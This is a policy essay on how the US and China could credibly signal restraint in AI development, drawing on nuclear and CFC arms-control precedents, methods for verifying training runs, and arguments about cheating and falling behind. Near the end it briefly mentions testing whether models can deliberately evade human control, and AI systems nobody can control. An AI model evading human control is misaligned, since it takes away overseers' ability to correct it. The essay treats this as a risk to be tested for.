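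A government could begin on its own with a modest step, such as declaring its training runs. Its rival would be more likely to match this step than to match a long pause, because it could do so without slowing down. But the step would also be weaker evidence of sincerity, because an insincere government could take it too without giving up much.

The 1958 test pause shows that rivals can stop in the middle of an arms race, at least for a time. A shock could also make governments more willing to cooperate before the technology slows down. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) mention the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks. They think an AI-enabled attack or a near miss might have a similar effect. Even after the missile crisis, Khrushchev took about nine months to accept a limited test ban.

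### What outsiders can see of a training run

Foreign instruments can detect a large nuclear explosion from thousands of miles away. But a training run happens inside a data centre, which may look much the same from outside whatever its chips are computing. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that satellites can find most sites with the equivalent of 10,000 or more Nvidia H100 AI chips. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips, though, can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container.

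These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is trying to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Even after a careful search, they expect about a million of the world's 20 million leading AI chips to have no known owner. Smaller sites will also matter more as developers learn to produce dangerous capabilities with less computation.

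Researchers have proposed many ways to check AI development, but few of the technical ones are ready. Baker and colleagues describe six methods: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. States could start on the last three with little preparation, but could probably evade the technical methods until engineers make substantial progress. Ansari reports estimates that chips with built-in meters would take between 18 months and four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would record a coded fingerprint of all data entering or leaving a data centre. Inspectors could then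 test a random sample of the records. With 3,200 tests, they would have a 96% chance of catching an operator that had misreported one record in a thousand, however many records there were. A small team could build a demonstration device in a few months, but it could not reveal an undeclared data centre. Chinese and Western researchers also found in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) that the available methods vary in maturity and need more testing.

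Better instruments may not resolve disputes over verification, because inspectors who can confirm compliance can also learn secrets. Daley points out that the inspection quotas each side proposed in the test ban talks were political judgments about how much doubt a government could accept. He thinks AI could make this worse. A country that fears espionage will allow less access, its critics abroad will cite the remaining doubt to demand more, and those demands will increase the fear of espionage. AI tools may intensify the conflict by helping inspectors infer secrets from harmless-looking data.

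Daley answers that monitors only have to catch serious cheating early enough for the other side to respond, not prove that nobody is cheating. Governments took a similar approach in 1963, when they left underground tests out of the test ban. An AI rule could likewise cover only the largest training runs at known sites. The work it permits might still be dangerous, because developers can now give a model new abilities without another training run by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

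As the nuclear cuts of 1991 showed, this objection applies more to a lasting agreement than to a rival's first response.

### Judging a government and its companies

Governments ran the nuclear and biological weapons programmes, whereas private companies build the most advanced AI models. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that these companies can alter global security faster than states can design regulations. A rival therefore has to judge both the state and its companies. For example, a rival that is 80% confident that a government means to enforce a rule, and 70% confident that the companies would then obey, should be only 56% confident that the country will hold back.

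Patell and Guest reply that rivals may not distinguish between a state and its companies. They cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose AlphaGo system played the board game Go better than any human, as an extension of American state power. The link between the companies and the state is partly real, because the US military has awarded AI contracts to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. A rival that thinks this way would count a strict rule for these companies as restraint by the state. It would also blame the state for a reckless product that the government had tried to stop.

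The 1978 ban on CFC sprays is the closest precedent here, because the United States restricted private companies. The Europeans doubted the government's motives, not whether American companies would obey.

Private ownership also has some advantages for a state that wants to be believed. Competitors have a reason to report each other's violations, and a company's employees can speak to journalists more safely than the staff of a secret weapons laboratory. Some developers may even want limits. On 28 July 2026, amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* reports, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI development. Signing such a request requires little sacrifice, so a rival would learn more if the same companies let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

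### The risk of falling behind

Many American officials worry less that a rival would doubt their restraint than that the rival would take advantage of it. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing AI development, he said he did not know, because China might not pause and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. Cankaya and colleagues quote the exchange as evidence that people still disagree about whether a country can safely hold back alone.

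Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants international limits on AI because it intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would enforce a treaty against American companies, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They add that China is behind in models and chips, so it would gain from slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up. If they are right, restraint without a treaty would be even worse for the United States, because China could benefit without breaking any promise.

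The fear of cheating is reasonable, since the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty that banned such weapons. The claim that China would cheat on AI safety is less secure because it is inferred largely from China's behaviour under trade agreements. Cheating on a trade agreement brings in money, whereas cheating on AI safety could also cause a disaster in China.

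A narrower version of the argument does not depend on Chinese motives. Baker and colleagues point out that if terrorists could use a certain kind of AI system to obtain weapons of mass destruction, one country's caution would do little good as long as another country built the same system carelessly. The cautious country would lose ground and remain in danger. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) concludes that restraint is rational only when each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too. Wagman proposes a pact that would rely on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes instead of trust.

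Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, disputes the belief that dropping safeguards makes a country safer, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". He rejects its three assumptions: that the faster country will gain a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation, and that the lead outweighs the safety given up. He reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, and that companies often find well-designed rules helpful. He argues that a country without safeguards becomes more vulnerable first to propaganda and cyberattacks, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI systems that nobody can control.

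Abiri makes a good case against abolishing safety rules, but a weaker one for a long pause. If leads disappear within months, racing for one makes less sense, but a country that stopped for a year could also lose the lead it had. And if good rules cost little, as he claims, adopting them may not signal much concern for safety. A government can easily defend a rule at home if it helps the country's own companies, but a government that cared nothing about safety might adopt the same rule.

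A government could limit its losses by making its restraint conditional on its rival's, as Kennedy did with atmospheric tests in June 1963. But a country that paused training of large AI models on the same condition might not find out that its rival was still training them until the rival released a new model.

### What could make AI restraint easier to believe

Much AI regulation is public, which may help a government that wants rivals to believe it. China, the European Union and California have all adopted binding rules, and foreign analysts can read the text, look for exemptions and follow how officials enforce it. They could not do this with the Soviet biological programme. Dodge and Hochberg complain that American courts hold American companies to the rules, but this gives Chinese analysts a reason to believe in an American law. American analysts would have less reason to believe in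 a Chinese law if Dodge and Hochberg are right about the party's control over enforcement.

Leading developers also publish reports on how they tested their models for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can repeat some of these tests once a model is available, much as European companies could analyse an American spray can. But outsiders cannot learn from the reports what a developer is doing with unreleased models, and Baker and colleagues note that some companies' published safety plans contain no real commitments. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests that the United States and China could go further and share methods of testing whether a model can discover new pathogens or deliberately evade human control. They would need to choose carefully what to share, since published American research appears to have helped the Soviet biological weapons programme.

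The US and Chinese governments can also discuss a new rule in private. In September 2026 President Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Either government could use the dialogue to explain a restriction before announcing it, which almost none of the historical senders did. Talks can also produce promises that mean little. In November the two leaders agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

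Perhaps the most helpful feature of advanced AI for signaling is that it could harm the country that builds it. Leaders of AI companies in both countries have begun to speak more openly about this danger, according to CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Suppose a new model would bring a country benefits worth 10 but might cause an accident there with harm of 300. A government that put the chance of an accident at 5% would expect harm of 15, more than the benefit, and would hold back even if its rival went ahead. One that put the chance at 1% would expect harm of only 3 and would build the model. Holding back would therefore show that a government took the danger seriously.

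Restraint would be weaker evidence that a government believes AI is dangerous if an accident in either country could harm both, because a government that believed this might decide that stopping alone would not protect it. Restraint would also reveal little about benign intent, since even a government that wanted to dominate its rivals would avoid building a system it could not control.
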